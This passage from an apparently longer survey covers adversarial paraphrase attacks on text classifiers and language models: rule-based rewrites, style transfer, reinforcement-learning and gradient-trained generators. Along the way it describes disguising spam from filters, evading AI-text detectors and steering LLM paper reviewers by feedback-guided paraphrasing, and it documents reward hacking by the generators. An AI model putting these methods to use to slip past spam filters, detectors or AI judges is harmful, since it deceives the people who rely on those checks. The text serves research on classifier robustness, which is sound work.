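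Ribeiro and colleagues made rules by extracting the words that differed between an original and a successful paraphrase, sometimes with a neighbouring word or its part of speech. They dropped rules that, by their score, kept the meaning less than 90% of the time, and chose a small set whose errors overlapped as little as possible. Replacing "movie" with "film" flipped 2% of the sentiment classifier's correct predictions, and replacing "is" with "was" flipped 4%. Experts then reviewed 20 rules for each task and kept at most ten they considered harmless. Together, the accepted rules flipped 10.9% of correct predictions on sentiment and 14.2% on the picture questions, while rules the experts wrote themselves flipped about 3%.

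These rates are lower than those for individual paraphrases because a rule makes the same tiny edit everywhere, but that edit shows what is wrong with the classifier. For example, one rule changed "What" to "Which" in questions about pictures, and none of the classifier's training questions began with "Which". Retraining on rewritten examples also worked better than it had for SCPN. The error rate on rule-edited texts fell from 12.6% to 3.4% on sentiment and from 12.6% to 1.4% on the picture questions. As with SCPN, the retrained classifiers were tested on the same edits used to train them.

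### Changing what a review is about

*CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) changes the product a review describes while trying to preserve its sentiment, so a positive review of a knife should become a positive review of a phone case. Its encoder-decoder first learns to copy Amazon reviews, with the product category as an extra input. A separate category classifier then guides the decoder until changing that input produces a review of a different kind of product. With ten categories, each review has nine alternatives, and the attack keeps the one that gives the victim classifier the highest error. The method therefore uses some feedback from the victim, but only to choose among rewrites, not to train the decoder.

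The victim was a convolutional network with 91.9% accuracy on the original reviews. Wang and colleagues plot its accuracy falling as more categories become available, but they give no success rate comparable with the others here. They also assumed that the sentiment stayed the same, without having people check. Their example makes this doubtful. A happy customer's "only switched because i got tired of the same old knife" became "only problem because i got tired of the same old kindle". The rewritten review still opens with praise, but it now mentions a problem, and the victim labelled it negative.

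They did test whether the errors were specific to one classifier. They retrained the classifier from scratch and ran it on 1,000 rewrites that had fooled the earlier version. It labelled only 49.3% of them correctly, compared with 83% to 85% of successful examples from two token-modification attacks. Wang and colleagues conclude that their attacks are more natural and meaningful. But the retrained classifier would also score low if many of the rewrites had changed sentiment, because any good classifier would give those the new label and the experiment would count that as an error. Human judgments would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

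### Changing the style

*Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the highest success rates without feedback. Its attack rewrites texts in the style of Shakespeare, Twitter, the Bible, Romantic poetry or song lyrics. First, a paraphraser trained on back-translations turns a sentence into plain English, which removes most of its style. A second model then adds the new style, having been trained, for example, to turn plain paraphrases of Bible verses back into the original verses. Both models are versions of GPT-2, a language model without a separate encoder. The attack tries the five styles in turn, then repeats them with a new random seed, until the classifier's label changes or the attack has queried the classifier 50 times.

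Qi and colleagues attacked three classifiers, which they made by fine-tuning BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, pretrained language models from 2018 and 2019. They also ran SCPN with the same limit of 50 queries. The ranges below are across the three classifiers.

| Task | Style transfer | SCPN |
|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment | 91–96% | 53–65% |
| Hate speech | 31–59% | 1–8% |
| News topic | 58–90% | 31–51% |

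Qi and colleagues suspect that hate speech is harder to attack because it contains abusive words that reveal its class and are hard to paraphrase.

Film sentiment was the only task with a validity check. Three annotators voted on whether each of 200 successful rewrites kept the sentiment of its original, and found that 49.5% of the style transfer rewrites and 43% of the SCPN rewrites did. Since there are only two classes, the annotators agreed with the classifier on about half of its apparent mistakes. Multiplying these shares by the raw success rates gives validated success rates of roughly 45% to 48% for style transfer and 23% to 28% for SCPN. For Zhao and colleagues' generator, which makes small changes to a list of numbers that represents the sentence, only 3% were valid.

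So about half of style transfer's apparent success is not real. The remaining success rate is still high, and several features of the design help explain it. The attacker gets up to 50 tries, compared with ten in the 2018 experiments. The attack sets no minimum similarity and uses similarity only to choose between rewrites that have already succeeded. Each new seed also gives a new sentence, whereas SCPN can run out of templates. A classifier trained on ordinary film reviews is also likely to do badly on a review in biblical English, which is natural but unusual text. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) adds that uncontrolled style transfer may change a sentence's true label.

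Some of the successful rewrites are good. A reviewer had called a film about "hell houses" an eye-opener for anyone who did not know about them. The Twitter version began "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea", and the victim classifier labelled it negative. The style model also writes better English than SCPN, with about one grammatical error per film sentence compared with about three. In a related experiment, Qi and colleagues mixed 40 Bible-style sentences with 160 normal ones and asked people to pick out the machine-altered texts. Their F1 score, which combines how many they found with how many of their picks were right, was only 15 out of 100. Readers can evidently find a rewrite natural even when it changes the classifier's label.

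The share of SCPN's successes that were valid fell from 77% in 2018 to 43% in 2021, partly because the classifiers it was tested against had improved. BERT got 8% of film sentences wrong, compared with 17% for the older network, so fewer of the successes against it were real mistakes. If nothing else had differed, the odds that a success was valid would have fallen by a little more than half, taking validity from 77% to about 60%. The larger number of tries probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. An attacker who keeps rewriting a sentence that the classifier handles well will eventually produce a version with the opposite sentiment, which will be counted as a success.

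According to *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024), later attacks combine feedback with style transfer, which widens the set of rewrites that an optimising search can choose from. In *Transforming Chatbot Text*, Reddy and Stamp (2025) used sequence-to-sequence models to make chatbot text look more human and found that detectors became less accurate. In that task, however, the true label is the text's origin, which rewriting cannot change.

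### How often one paraphrase causes an error

An experimenter can measure how common the errors are, independent of the number of tries, by giving the classifier a single paraphrase of each text that people have confirmed is good. Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) did this for entailment in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*. An encoder-decoder wrote 14,400 paraphrases, and Verma and colleagues discarded 83% of them as too close to the originals. Crowdworkers accepted only 55% of the rest as grammatical and similar in meaning. Verma and colleagues then paired the accepted sentences with their originals and checked by hand whether the correct answer was still the same. It had changed in 52 of 1,178 pairs.

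On the remaining 1,126 pairs, the best classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, changed its answer 8% of the time. BERT and GPT-3 changed theirs about 10% of the time, and two older designs 15% to 17%. Many of these changes were from wrong to right. RoBERTa misclassified 5.5% of the paraphrases whose originals it had classified correctly, about a third of its 16% error rate on the originals. The theory predicts that the first rate will be lower than the second.

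The 52 excluded pairs would have mattered a great deal if Verma and colleagues had kept them under their old labels. They are 4.4% of the total, while RoBERTa's rate of new errors was 5.5%. If RoBERTa had answered the excluded pairs as reliably as the others, about 44% of its apparent errors would have been correct answers. (This calculation is not theirs.) Qi and colleagues' annotators found a similar share for style transfer, though on a different task and with much wilder rewrites.

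Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, give a formula that separates hard problems from awkward wordings. Let θ be the share of a problem's paraphrases that a model gets right. The probability that the model is right on both of two paraphrases or wrong on both is

P_C = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)],

where the average is over problems. Take a model with 80% accuracy. If it always gets all the paraphrases of a problem right or all of them wrong, P_C is 1 and wording makes no difference. If it gets 80% of the paraphrases right on every problem, P_C is 0.68, and an attacker could break any problem by rewording it a few times. For RoBERTa in Verma and colleagues' experiment, the figure is about 0.92. It would be 0.73 if all the problems were equally vulnerable, so most of its errors come from the problem and comparatively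 few from the wording.

Srikanth and colleagues applied the measure to about 15,000 human-checked paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems. More pretraining made models much more consistent, while fine-tuning did not. No model was both highly accurate and highly consistent.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 use newer models but often change the task as well. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had to find the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong, before and after a single step was paraphrased. Between 10 and 15 of 285 answers changed from right to wrong, and between 10 and 16 changed from wrong to right. A human review of 60 of the paraphrases found a problem with one. Newer models still make this kind of error at a rate not far from RoBERTa's, though some of the changes may be random variation that would occur if the model read the same text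 twice. In a related test in *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 reworded the instructions to a labelling model but not the texts it labelled, and between 11% and 16% of the model's yes-or-no labels changed. *Talking Like a Phisher* (2025) reports that scam-call transcripts rewritten by large language models significantly lowered the accuracy of ten classifiers, but it relies on an automatic score to show that the meaning survived.

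A generate-and-test experiment can therefore estimate how often a classifier errs on a given paraphraser's output, but not how many errors a directed attacker would find. Even if ten paraphrases fail, an eleventh might work, or one in a style the paraphraser never uses. The difference between undirected and directed attacks can be large. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared the two on language models that score scientific papers. Plain paraphrasing raised the scores only slightly, while paraphrasing guided by the reviewer's feedback raised them consistently, for papers from five conferences and with every attacking model. In 2018, Iyyer and colleagues had made a similar suggestion for classifiers, that the victim's response could guide the choice of template.

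## Experiments that train the generator by reinforcement learning

A generator that learns from the victim classifier can focus on the kinds of rewrite that the classifier misclassifies. The first generator trained by reinforcement learning, in 2017, soon wrote gibberish. Later generators, which started from models that could already paraphrase, rarely wrote it, but they still tended to change the meaning of the original text.

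### The REINFORCE gradient

Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the final score. Training moves every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score. This requires the score to vary smoothly with the parameters, which it stops doing when the model generates text by picking individual words. If a tiny change in the parameters raises the probability of "great" from 0.300 to 0.301, the sentence already sampled stays the same. The classifier's output therefore stays the same too, and the generator has no gradient to learn from.

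REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets around this by using the gradient of the probabilities instead. With π(x′|x) as the generator's probability of writing x′ and r(x, x′) as the reward, the expected reward is

E[r] = Σ π(x′|x) r(x, x′),

summed over all possible rewrites. Only π depends on the generator's parameters. The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so

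∇E[r] = E[r(x, x′) ∇ log π(x′|x)].

The right-hand side is an average over the generator's own rewrites, so we can estimate it by sampling. Training raises the log probability of each sampled text in proportion to its reward. The victim can be a black box, because the method uses only its output, not its gradient. However, all the words in a rewrite get the same credit, even if only one of them fooled the classifier.

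REINFORCE's gradient estimate is right on average but very noisy. Suppose the generator samples one of two rewrites with equal probability, and the first gets a reward of 5 and the second 6. Training should make the second slightly more likely. But if the generator samples the first, REINFORCE raises the first rewrite's logit (the raw score that determines its probability) by 2.5, and if it samples the second, REINFORCE lowers the first rewrite's logit by 3. The average change is the correct −0.25, but each update is at least ten times as large, and the two updates point in opposite directions.

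The usual remedy is to replace r with r − b, where the baseline b is an estimate of the typical reward. With b = 5.5 in this example, the update is −0.25 whichever rewrite the generator draws. Subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged as long as b does not depend on the rewrite that was drawn. The experiments below choose b in quite different ways.

### Rewriting spam

In *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, Wong (2017) used REINFORCE to train a generator to disguise spam as ordinary mail. The data were about 17,000 spam messages and 16,500 legitimate ones, the latter from the energy company Enron. To reduce the computation needed for training, Wong cut each message to 30 tokens and limited the vocabulary to 4,628 words, replacing all others with a marker.

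The victim was a naive Bayes filter, which ignores word order and multiplies together one piece of evidence per word. It was 96.0% accurate on the shortened messages. A separate encoder-decoder, trained to reproduce emails, acted as a judge of meaning: the more alike its encodings of the original and the rewrite, the higher their similarity. The generator began as a copy of this judge, so at first it simply reproduced its input. Its reward was

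r = λ p(not spam | x′) + (1 − λ) similarity(x, x′),

and Wong tried values of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 for λ. The baseline was a running average of past rewards.

Wong first trained the generator on 1,717 spam messages. Many rewrites raised the filter's "not spam" probability, but none of the printed examples from this run pushed a message over the 0.5 threshold. For instance, the probability for an advertisement that began "dear customer" rose from 0.00008 to 0.002. That multiplied the odds by 25, but reaching the threshold required a factor of about 12,500. The reward formula uses the probability itself and not its logarithm, so at λ = 0.5 the 25-fold rise added only 0.001 to the reward. (Both calculations use Wong's figures but are not in the paper.) A generator attacking a very confident filter therefore gets almost no reward for this kind of progress.

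Some of the edits were sensible. The generator learned to remove words that the filter associates with spam, such as "prize" and "best". But it often replaced them with the unknown-word marker, which would not work in a real email.

In every run, the output deteriorated and the generator collapsed within one to four passes through the data, too early for Wong to measure a success rate. The paper names three failures:

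- **Semantic divergence.** The rewrite lost the original's meaning. A lottery notice turned into something about "our teens health health promotions". This happened mostly at high values of λ.
- **Reward hacking.** The generator exploited the filter's indifference to word order by stringing together office vocabulary from Enron, such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda".
- **Mode collapse.** Eventually the generator wrote repetitive, nearly meaningless words whatever the input.

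The generator can hack the reward because the formula adds its two terms, so fooling the filter thoroughly can make up for a complete loss of meaning. At λ = 0.95, an exact copy of a spam message scores about 0.05, while a string of Enron jargon with no similarity to the original can score 0.95. At equal weights, both score about 0.5.

Wong favours an explanation of mode collapse from earlier work on dialogue models. Once a generator reaches a point where all its outputs score badly, the rewards indicate that the outputs are poor but not how to improve them. To make rewards less scarce, Wong tried training on only the 171 spam messages about which the filter was least certain. The substitutions looked more meaningful at first, but the generator still collapsed after several passes. One rewrite from this run crossed the threshold. It raised the score of a letter from the supposed son of a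 late president from 0.008 to 0.984, but it ended in "president - president president ceo".

### Pretraining on paraphrases and typos

Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, gave their generator a much better start by pretraining it on 5 million paraphrase pairs, with random typos in up to 10% of the words. In their illustration, the model learns to turn "movie was good" into "film is gud".

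The decoder works on two levels because no fixed vocabulary can list every misspelling. One network selects the next word, and another spells it letter by letter, either correctly or with an error. A further component learns to predict the victim's output from the encoded text, and so learns which words the victim relies on. The decoder uses this information to select where to make changes.

Training was "self-critical", which means that the generator's own best guess serves as the baseline. For each text, the generator writes one version by sampling and another by always taking the most probable next word. The sampled version becomes more probable only if it earns more than the other. The reward was

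r = (1 − p) + 0.5 × similarity of meaning + 0.25 × similarity of spelling,

where p is the victim's probability for the true class. Like Wong's formula, it is a sum.

The attacked models were two convolutional networks of a type already a few years old in 2019, each about 90% accurate. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other sorted news into four topics. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the relative fall in accuracy that the generator caused on both tasks. On film reviews, the trained generator reduced accuracy to 18.5%, a relative fall of 79%, compared with 38% before reinforcement learning. Back-translation through German caused a fall of 25%, and DeepWordBug, which finds the important words and misspells them, caused one of 69%. On news, the falls were 72% for the generator after reinforcement learning, 34% before it, 22% for back-translation and 66% for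 DeepWordBug.

Vijayaraghavan and Roy also showed workers 100 rewrites that had fooled a classifier and asked for their sentiment. The workers' labels matched those of the original texts 94.6% of the time. This is the best result for label preservation in any of these experiments, but it may overstate how well the method works. The workers saw the original next to the rewrite, which may have influenced their answers. Full-length film reviews also tend to express an opinion several times, so a few edits are unlikely to reverse it. The workers rated the similarity of the two texts at only 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3.

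Several of the printed examples change the sentiment. One review said that "the screenplay was OK", and the rewrite called it "mediocre" and "too generic". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, with some justification. In another, the generator inserted "disappointing" into a list of compliments. The rewrites are also far from natural, with misspellings such as "charmng" and "delightfull".

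When Vijayaraghavan and Roy rewarded the generator almost entirely for fooling the classifier, its output drifted away from the original text, but they report no collapse. In a story about talks with a company's "stricken parent firm", for example, the firm became "stricken parents and children". Vijayaraghavan and Roy attribute this relative stability to the pretraining. Their method had no KL penalty, which suggests that good pretraining can prevent collapse without one, at least for a while.

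### An all-or-nothing reward

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, outlined a method that starts from a stronger paraphraser, and published the full results in 2024. Their generator was a version of T5, an encoder-decoder pretrained on a very large collection of text, that another developer had already trained to paraphrase. A pass through the training data works as follows:

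1. The generator samples one rewrite of each original.
2. Automatic checks decide whether the rewrite is valid.
3. The victim classifier scores it, and the program computes the reward.
4. The program subtracts a baseline and a KL penalty, and REINFORCE updates the generator.
5. The generator writes 48 new candidates for each text, which the program uses to update the baselines and to measure success on held-out texts.

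The reward is

r(x, x′) = max(0, min(10, 35 δ V)),

where V is the fall in the victim's confidence in the true label. The gate δ is 1 if the rewrite passes all the checks and 0 if it fails any. Since the gate multiplies V, a generator cannot compensate for a failed check by fooling the classifier more thoroughly, as it could with Wong's reward. Enron jargon would earn nothing.

The reward reaches its maximum of 10 when the victim's confidence falls by 0.29. If the victim starts out 99% confident, a rewrite that leaves it 70% confident gets the same reward as one that leaves it 1% confident, even though only the second flips the label. The generator therefore gets plenty of reward early in training, unlike in the spam experiment, but the reward gives no incentive to lower confidence by more than 0.29.

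To open the gate, a rewrite has to meet five validity constraints:

- **No contradiction.** A model trained to judge entailment must put the probability that the rewrite contradicts the original below 0.2. This is the stand-in for label preservation.
- **Similar meaning.** The cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings must be at least 0.8.
- **Acceptable grammar.** A model trained on judgments of grammaticality must give the rewrite a probability of at least 0.5 of being acceptable.
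- **Similar length.** The two texts must be within 30 characters of each other.
- **No added contrast phrase.** The rewrite cannot begin or end with a phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless" unless the original does.

Roth and colleagues added the length and contrast rules after seeing what their generator did without them.

Each text's baseline is the average reward of its 48 latest candidates. A rewrite of a vulnerable text therefore has to beat a high baseline, while almost any success on a resistant text counts as a large improvement. The KL penalty, as calculated earlier, was small compared with the reward.

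### Results by decoding method

One victim labelled extracts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other labelled fragments of financial news as positive, negative or neutral from an investor's point of view. Both were compact pretrained models from the BERT family. Roth and colleagues used only texts of up to 32 tokens that the victim had classified correctly, which left 359 film texts and 159 financial texts for testing. The table gives the nominal success rates with 48 candidates per text. The number after "trained" is the sampling temperature during training.

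| Generator | Sampling | Beam search | Diverse beam search, 6 groups | Diverse beam search, 48 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, untrained | 30.6% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 24.5% |
| Films, trained (0.85) | 41.8% | 85.5% | 43.2% | 66.0% |
| Films, trained (1.15) | 46.8% | 85.5% | 57.7% | 37.3% |
| Finance, untrained | 20.8% | 11.3% | 13.2% | 21.4% |
| Finance, trained (0.85) | 72.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 76.1% |
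| Finance, trained (1.15) | 83.6% | 88.1% | 79.9% | 77.4% |

On both tasks, plain beam search was the worst decoding method before reinforcement learning and the best after it, probably because it looks for the most probable rewrites. Before this training, those are mostly near-copies of the original that don't fool the classifier. Training makes adversarial rewrites the most probable, so beam search finds them.

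The paper is inconsistent about its main result. The text gives the best success rates as 61.9% on films and 82.0% on finance, but the results table gives 85.5% and 88.1%, and the comparison with other attacks uses the higher pair. On films, the trained generator did worse than several word-substitution attacks that need little computation if 61.9% is right, but much better than them if 85.5% is.

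For each condition, Roth and colleagues trained three generators from different random starting points (seeds) and reported the one that did best on the validation texts. They report substantial variation between seeds and say that some models failed to train properly. This variation probably explains some of the odd patterns in the table, such as the fall from 66.0% to 37.3% when only the training temperature changed.

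### Comparison with word substitution

Roth and colleagues ran nine token-modification attacks under the same five constraints. The table shows four of them, with the average number of victim queries per text in brackets.

| Attack | Films | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 67.7% (52) | 50.9% (72) |
| BAE-R | 65.2% (53) | 60.4% (76) |
| IGA | 86.9% (512) | 76.1% (860) |
| Most thorough search | 93.9% (976) | 91.2% (1,331) |
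| Trained paraphraser | 85.5% (48) | 88.1% (48) |

TextFooler and IGA take substitutes from word embeddings, and BAE-R takes them from a language model. The most thorough search also uses a language model, and can add, delete or replace words. It was the only attack that beat the trained paraphraser on both tasks. The paraphraser averaged 19.6 successful rewrites out of 48 for each original on films and 27.6 on finance, whereas each search stops at its first success.

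The table leaves out the queries used in training. After each pass, the method generates 48 candidates for every training text to update the baselines, and 48 for every validation text. On films, this comes to about 163,000 queries per pass, including the rewrites used for the updates themselves. If training ran for the maximum of 100 passes, the total would be about 16 million. The generator would then have to attack some 17,600 reviews before it had used fewer queries than the most thorough search. (These figures follow from the published settings, but the paper does not give them, and training usually has to run for less than the maximum to stop early.)

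The trained generator's advantage was smaller on Li and Roth's question data. Averaged over three seeds, it succeeded on 95.8% of questions against one victim and 97.9% against the other, compared with 42% and 47% before training. But questions are short, so searching them takes few queries. The most thorough search reached 91.2% and 94.1% with 150 and 130 queries, and BAE-R reached 88.5% and 89.3% with about 30, fewer than the generator's 48.

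### What the generator learned to write

During training, the generator learned many tricks besides paraphrasing. Roth and colleagues illustrate them with a review that calls the film *Safe Conduct* ambitious and well-intentioned but says that it "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". A proper paraphrase would replace "fails to hit" with "misses". The last column of this table, which is not from the paper, gives the constraint that ought to catch each trick.

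| Trick | Change to the review | Relevant constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Drops "fails to", so the film hits the bull's-eye | No contradiction |
| Double negative | "fails to fail to hit" | No contradiction |
| Truncation | Stops after the praise | Similar length |
| Padding | Adds "and and and" at the end | Acceptable grammar |
| Contrast phrase | Opens with "although" and closes with "nonetheless" | No added contrast phrase |
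| Foreign words | "ambitieux et well-intentioned" | None specifically |
| Phone numbers | Adds a number at the end, twice | None specifically |
| Rhetorical question | Adds "but why?" | None specifically |

Roth and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tricks are reward hacking, and they had to revise the reward repeatedly early on. They argue that a reward made of imperfect checks can still be useful if reward hacking stays limited. But several of the tricks have no rule against them, and the existing rules depend on small models that make mistakes.

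The trained generators relied heavily on stock phrases. For a negative film review about unlikable characters and self-conscious hipness, all eight rewrites printed for beam search ended in "but there is something" or a cut-off version of it. The rewrites produced by sampling began with a statement that unlikable characters "may even have" or "might even have" some quality. Roth and colleagues conclude that training finds phrases that affect the predicted sentiment of many texts, and that the generator then inserts them everywhere. They would have preferred rewrites tailored to each original.

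This is a milder form of Wong's mode collapse. The sentences remain readable and still depend on the input, but they become more alike. When the generator sampled rewrites of one financial sentence, only four of its 48 candidates were distinct. The number of distinct word pairs in sampled output also fell during training, but it stayed roughly constant for the other decoding methods. Diverse beam search with 48 groups forced more variety but gave the least fluent text. Roth and colleagues judged six groups the best compromise, although plain beam search had a higher success rate.

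The stock phrases also show why the automatic checks fail to preserve the label. The original financial sentence, officially labelled negative, said that a company would "reduce a maximum of ten jobs". The generator wrote that the company "has succeeded in cutting" the jobs, or "will benefit from reducing" them. Neither version contradicts the original, and the embeddings remain close because nearly all the words are about the same thing. Yet an investor could easily read both as good news. A phrase that changes a competent classifier's sentiment prediction is likely to carry some sentiment itself, so a generator trained to find such phrases will often change the true label.

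In another sentence, net sales "decreased to" 49.8 million euros from 59.9 million. The generator replaced the quoted phrase with "were limited to", and the classifier's prediction changed from negative to neutral. Sales still fell by about a sixth, so the label should still be negative, and the rewrite is a genuine adversarial example in natural business English.

### A small human check

Three of the paper's co-authors judged whether rewrites of 41 financial texts had kept the original's label, without knowing which method had produced each rewrite. They followed the dataset's original labelling instructions. By majority vote, 59% of the trained generator's rewrites kept the label, compared with 50% for the most thorough search and 100% for the untrained paraphraser.

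The last comparison is not entirely fair to the trained generator. The untrained paraphraser could attack only 18 of the 41 texts, presumably the easiest ones, while the other two methods were also judged on the remaining 23. Still, the choice of texts alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 100% to 59%, and Roth and colleagues accept that training made the model a worse paraphraser. In 2022 they reported that people preferred the trained model's adversarial examples to those of the token-modification attacks, but here its lead over the search is only nine points in a small sample.

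Training still seems to have produced more valid attacks overall. The generator in this check used diverse beam search with six groups, which had a nominal success rate of about 80%. If 59% of those successes were valid, the valid success rate was roughly 47%, compared with 13% for the untrained paraphraser.

### Later training methods

Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, replaced REINFORCE with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can change the generator's probabilities. They started with FLAN-T5, a later version of T5, and trained it to paraphrase. For this training, they selected 96,000 of about 560,000 paraphrase pairs, keeping those whose sentences differed most in wording and word order while staying close in meaning.

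Kassem and Saad based half of the reward on lowering the victim's confidence in the true label and half on "mutual implication", the average probability that each text implies the other. This is stricter than checking for contradiction, because adding or omitting information also lowers the reward. They chose it because ordinary similarity scores can be too high for texts that differ in meaning. One popular score rates "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as very similar. They also applied a KL penalty, and they generated ten rewrites of each original and rewarded only the most fluent and faithful one.

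The experiments tested attacks on five classifiers for sentiment, news, hate speech and offensive language. The classifiers' average accuracy was between 63% and 90% on rewrites from the paraphraser before reinforcement learning, and between 35% and 42% on rewrites from the trained version. The two sets of averages may not cover the same tasks, because the paraphraser produced too few acceptable rewrites for some tasks before reinforcement learning. Retraining the classifiers on the new examples raised their accuracy on such rewrites by about eight points, but they still got more than half of them wrong.

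On film sentiment, three annotators judged 36 of the rewrites, and 72% had kept the original's label, compared with 52% for SCPN and 32% for style transfer, two attacks without a trained generator that were judged on similarly small samples. The stricter check may have helped, but more than a quarter of the rewrites still had the wrong label. Some rewrites keep the label but change the argument. One reviewer complained that films repeat the same ideas, then praised *The Bourne Identity* for proving that "a fresh take is always possible". The rewrite is also positive, but it gives almost the opposite reason, that the film proves "you dont need to reinvent the wheel".

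Kassem and Saad report one case of "generator collapse", on hate speech. They mean that the generator never learned to attack its victim and kept earning very low rewards, which is different from Wong's repetitive output. Pretrained paraphrasers evidently make collapse much less common, but the later studies also changed many other things, including the reward and the baseline, so the improvement can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

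In the master's thesis *Fast, fluent, fooling. Teaching machines to mislead text classifiers*, Maciąg (2024) found the same loss of variety as Roth and colleagues. The trained attackers settled on a narrow range of rewriting methods, which made their output less useful for retraining the victim. Maciąg also found that common measures of meaning miss negations and contradictions, and that an attack with an unsuitable measure can turn into style transfer. For a sentiment classifier, that would mean rewriting a negative review as a positive one, which would count as a successful attack even though the classifier labels the new review correctly.

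To address the weakness in Wong's reward, Maciąg proposes combining the scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low. In an invented example, one rewrite scores 0.98 for fooling the classifier and 0.10 for preserving meaning, while another scores 0.50 on both. The ordinary average gives the first rewrite a higher reward, 0.54 against 0.50. The harmonic mean lowers the first reward to 0.18 and leaves the second at 0.50, so training favors the balanced rewrite. Unlike a gate, the harmonic mean also gives partial credit for getting closer to an acceptable rewrite. It still depends on an accurate measure of meaning, and Maciąg's other proposals include adding an entailment model or using a large language model as the judge.

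Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. It doesn't use a reward during training. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train a paraphraser against Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Qwen had to answer multiple-choice exam questions by choosing one of four letters, much as a classifier chooses a class. In each training pair, the better paraphrase made Qwen fail while two other models kept their original answers.

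Qwen answered 81% of the 285 original questions correctly. Selecting the most damaging paraphrases from an untrained model reduced this to 75%, and three rounds of DPO reduced it to 71%. The further four-point drop is about 11 questions, a much smaller gain from training than Roth and colleagues reported for classifiers. This may be partly because the other models' answers had to stay the same, which rules out many paraphrases that change which answer is correct. When Dubrovsky and colleagues loosened that requirement, Qwen's score barely changed, but the other models did worse and the paraphrases often lost the original questions' meaning.

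## Experiments that train the generator through the classifier's gradients

REINFORCE gives the generator one score for each rewrite, without showing which words were responsible for it. An attacker who has the victim classifier's parameters can instead compute how its output would change with each word, and train the generator on that. Most of the experiments below, from 2017 to 2021, used the victim's gradients in roughly this way. The resulting rewrites fooled the victim classifiers but often changed the true label as well, because the gradient of a good sentiment classifier tends to point towards words that express the opposite sentiment.

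### The Gumbel-softmax

A classifier first replaces each word with its embedding, a vector that the rest of the network takes as input. The network also accepts vectors that don't match any real word, such as a mixture of the embeddings for "good" (98%) and "great" (2%). This mixture changes smoothly with the percentages, whereas replacing one word with the other changes the input abruptly.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, used such mixtures to pass gradients through a random choice. In a text generator, the method works as follows:

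1. The generator computes a probability πᵢ for each word. Suppose it gives "great" 50%, "good" 30% and "fine" 20%.
2. The program draws a random number gᵢ for each word and adds it to log πᵢ. The numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which has a convenient property: the word with the highest total is an exact random draw from the generator's probabilities. If the three numbers are 0.2, 1.1 and 0.3, the totals are −0.49, −0.10 and −1.31, and "good" wins.
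3. Instead of keeping only the winner, the program gives every word a weight, yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ), and rescales the weights to add up to one. At a temperature τ of 0.1, "good" gets 98%, "great" 2% and "fine" almost nothing.
4. The program mixes the victim's word embeddings in these proportions and passes the result to the victim.
5. The gradient of the victim's output runs back through the weights to the generator's parameters.

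All the randomness is in the numbers gᵢ, which do not depend on the generator. Once they are drawn, the victim classifier's output is a smooth function of the generator's parameters, so ordinary gradient-based training works.

At τ = 1, the same draw gives 51% "good", 34% "great" and 15% "fine", a mixture that resembles no real word. At a very low temperature, the mixtures are nearly pure, but the gradient is noisy because most draws barely respond to a change in the probabilities and an occasional near-tie responds very strongly. Jang and colleagues started with a high temperature and lowered it during training. They also described a "straight-through" version, which gives the next network the winning word itself but computes the gradient as if it had received the mixture.

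In one test, a network had to encode images of handwritten digits using 20 ten-way choices. Its loss was 101.5 with the Gumbel-softmax and 110.6 with REINFORCE (lower is better). An attacker using the Gumbel-softmax needs the parameters of the victim or of a substitute. Every part of the training score also has to be smooth, which rules out a gate like Roth and colleagues'. The victim receives mixtures of words while the generator is trained but real words afterwards, so the generator can do worse in use than it did in training.

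*GradEscape* (2025) applies the same idea to a detector of AI-written text by passing it probability-weighted embeddings. The paper warns that training on the label alone is not enough, because changing "yes" to "no" can reverse a text's meaning.

### Three losses for rewriting Yelp reviews

In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) used the Gumbel-softmax to attack classifiers of Yelp reviews. Their attack is "grey-box" in that the attacker has full access to the victim classifier while training the generator and needs none afterwards. The training set had about 407,000 reviews of up to 50 tokens, half of them positive. The main victim was a recurrent network with 96.8% accuracy.

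Their generator was an encoder-decoder that they had first trained to reproduce reviews word for word. They had also tried a pretrained paraphraser, but it did badly on Yelp reviews. Training then minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ₁ [λ₂ L_copy + (1 − λ₂) L_sim] + (1 − λ₁) L_adv

- **L_copy** is minus the log probability that the generator reproduces the original exactly.
- **L_sim** compares the average word embedding of the rewrite with that of the original. (The printed formula adds their similarity to the loss, which would push the two apart, so the sign must be a slip.)
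- **L_adv** is the log of the victim's probability for the true class.

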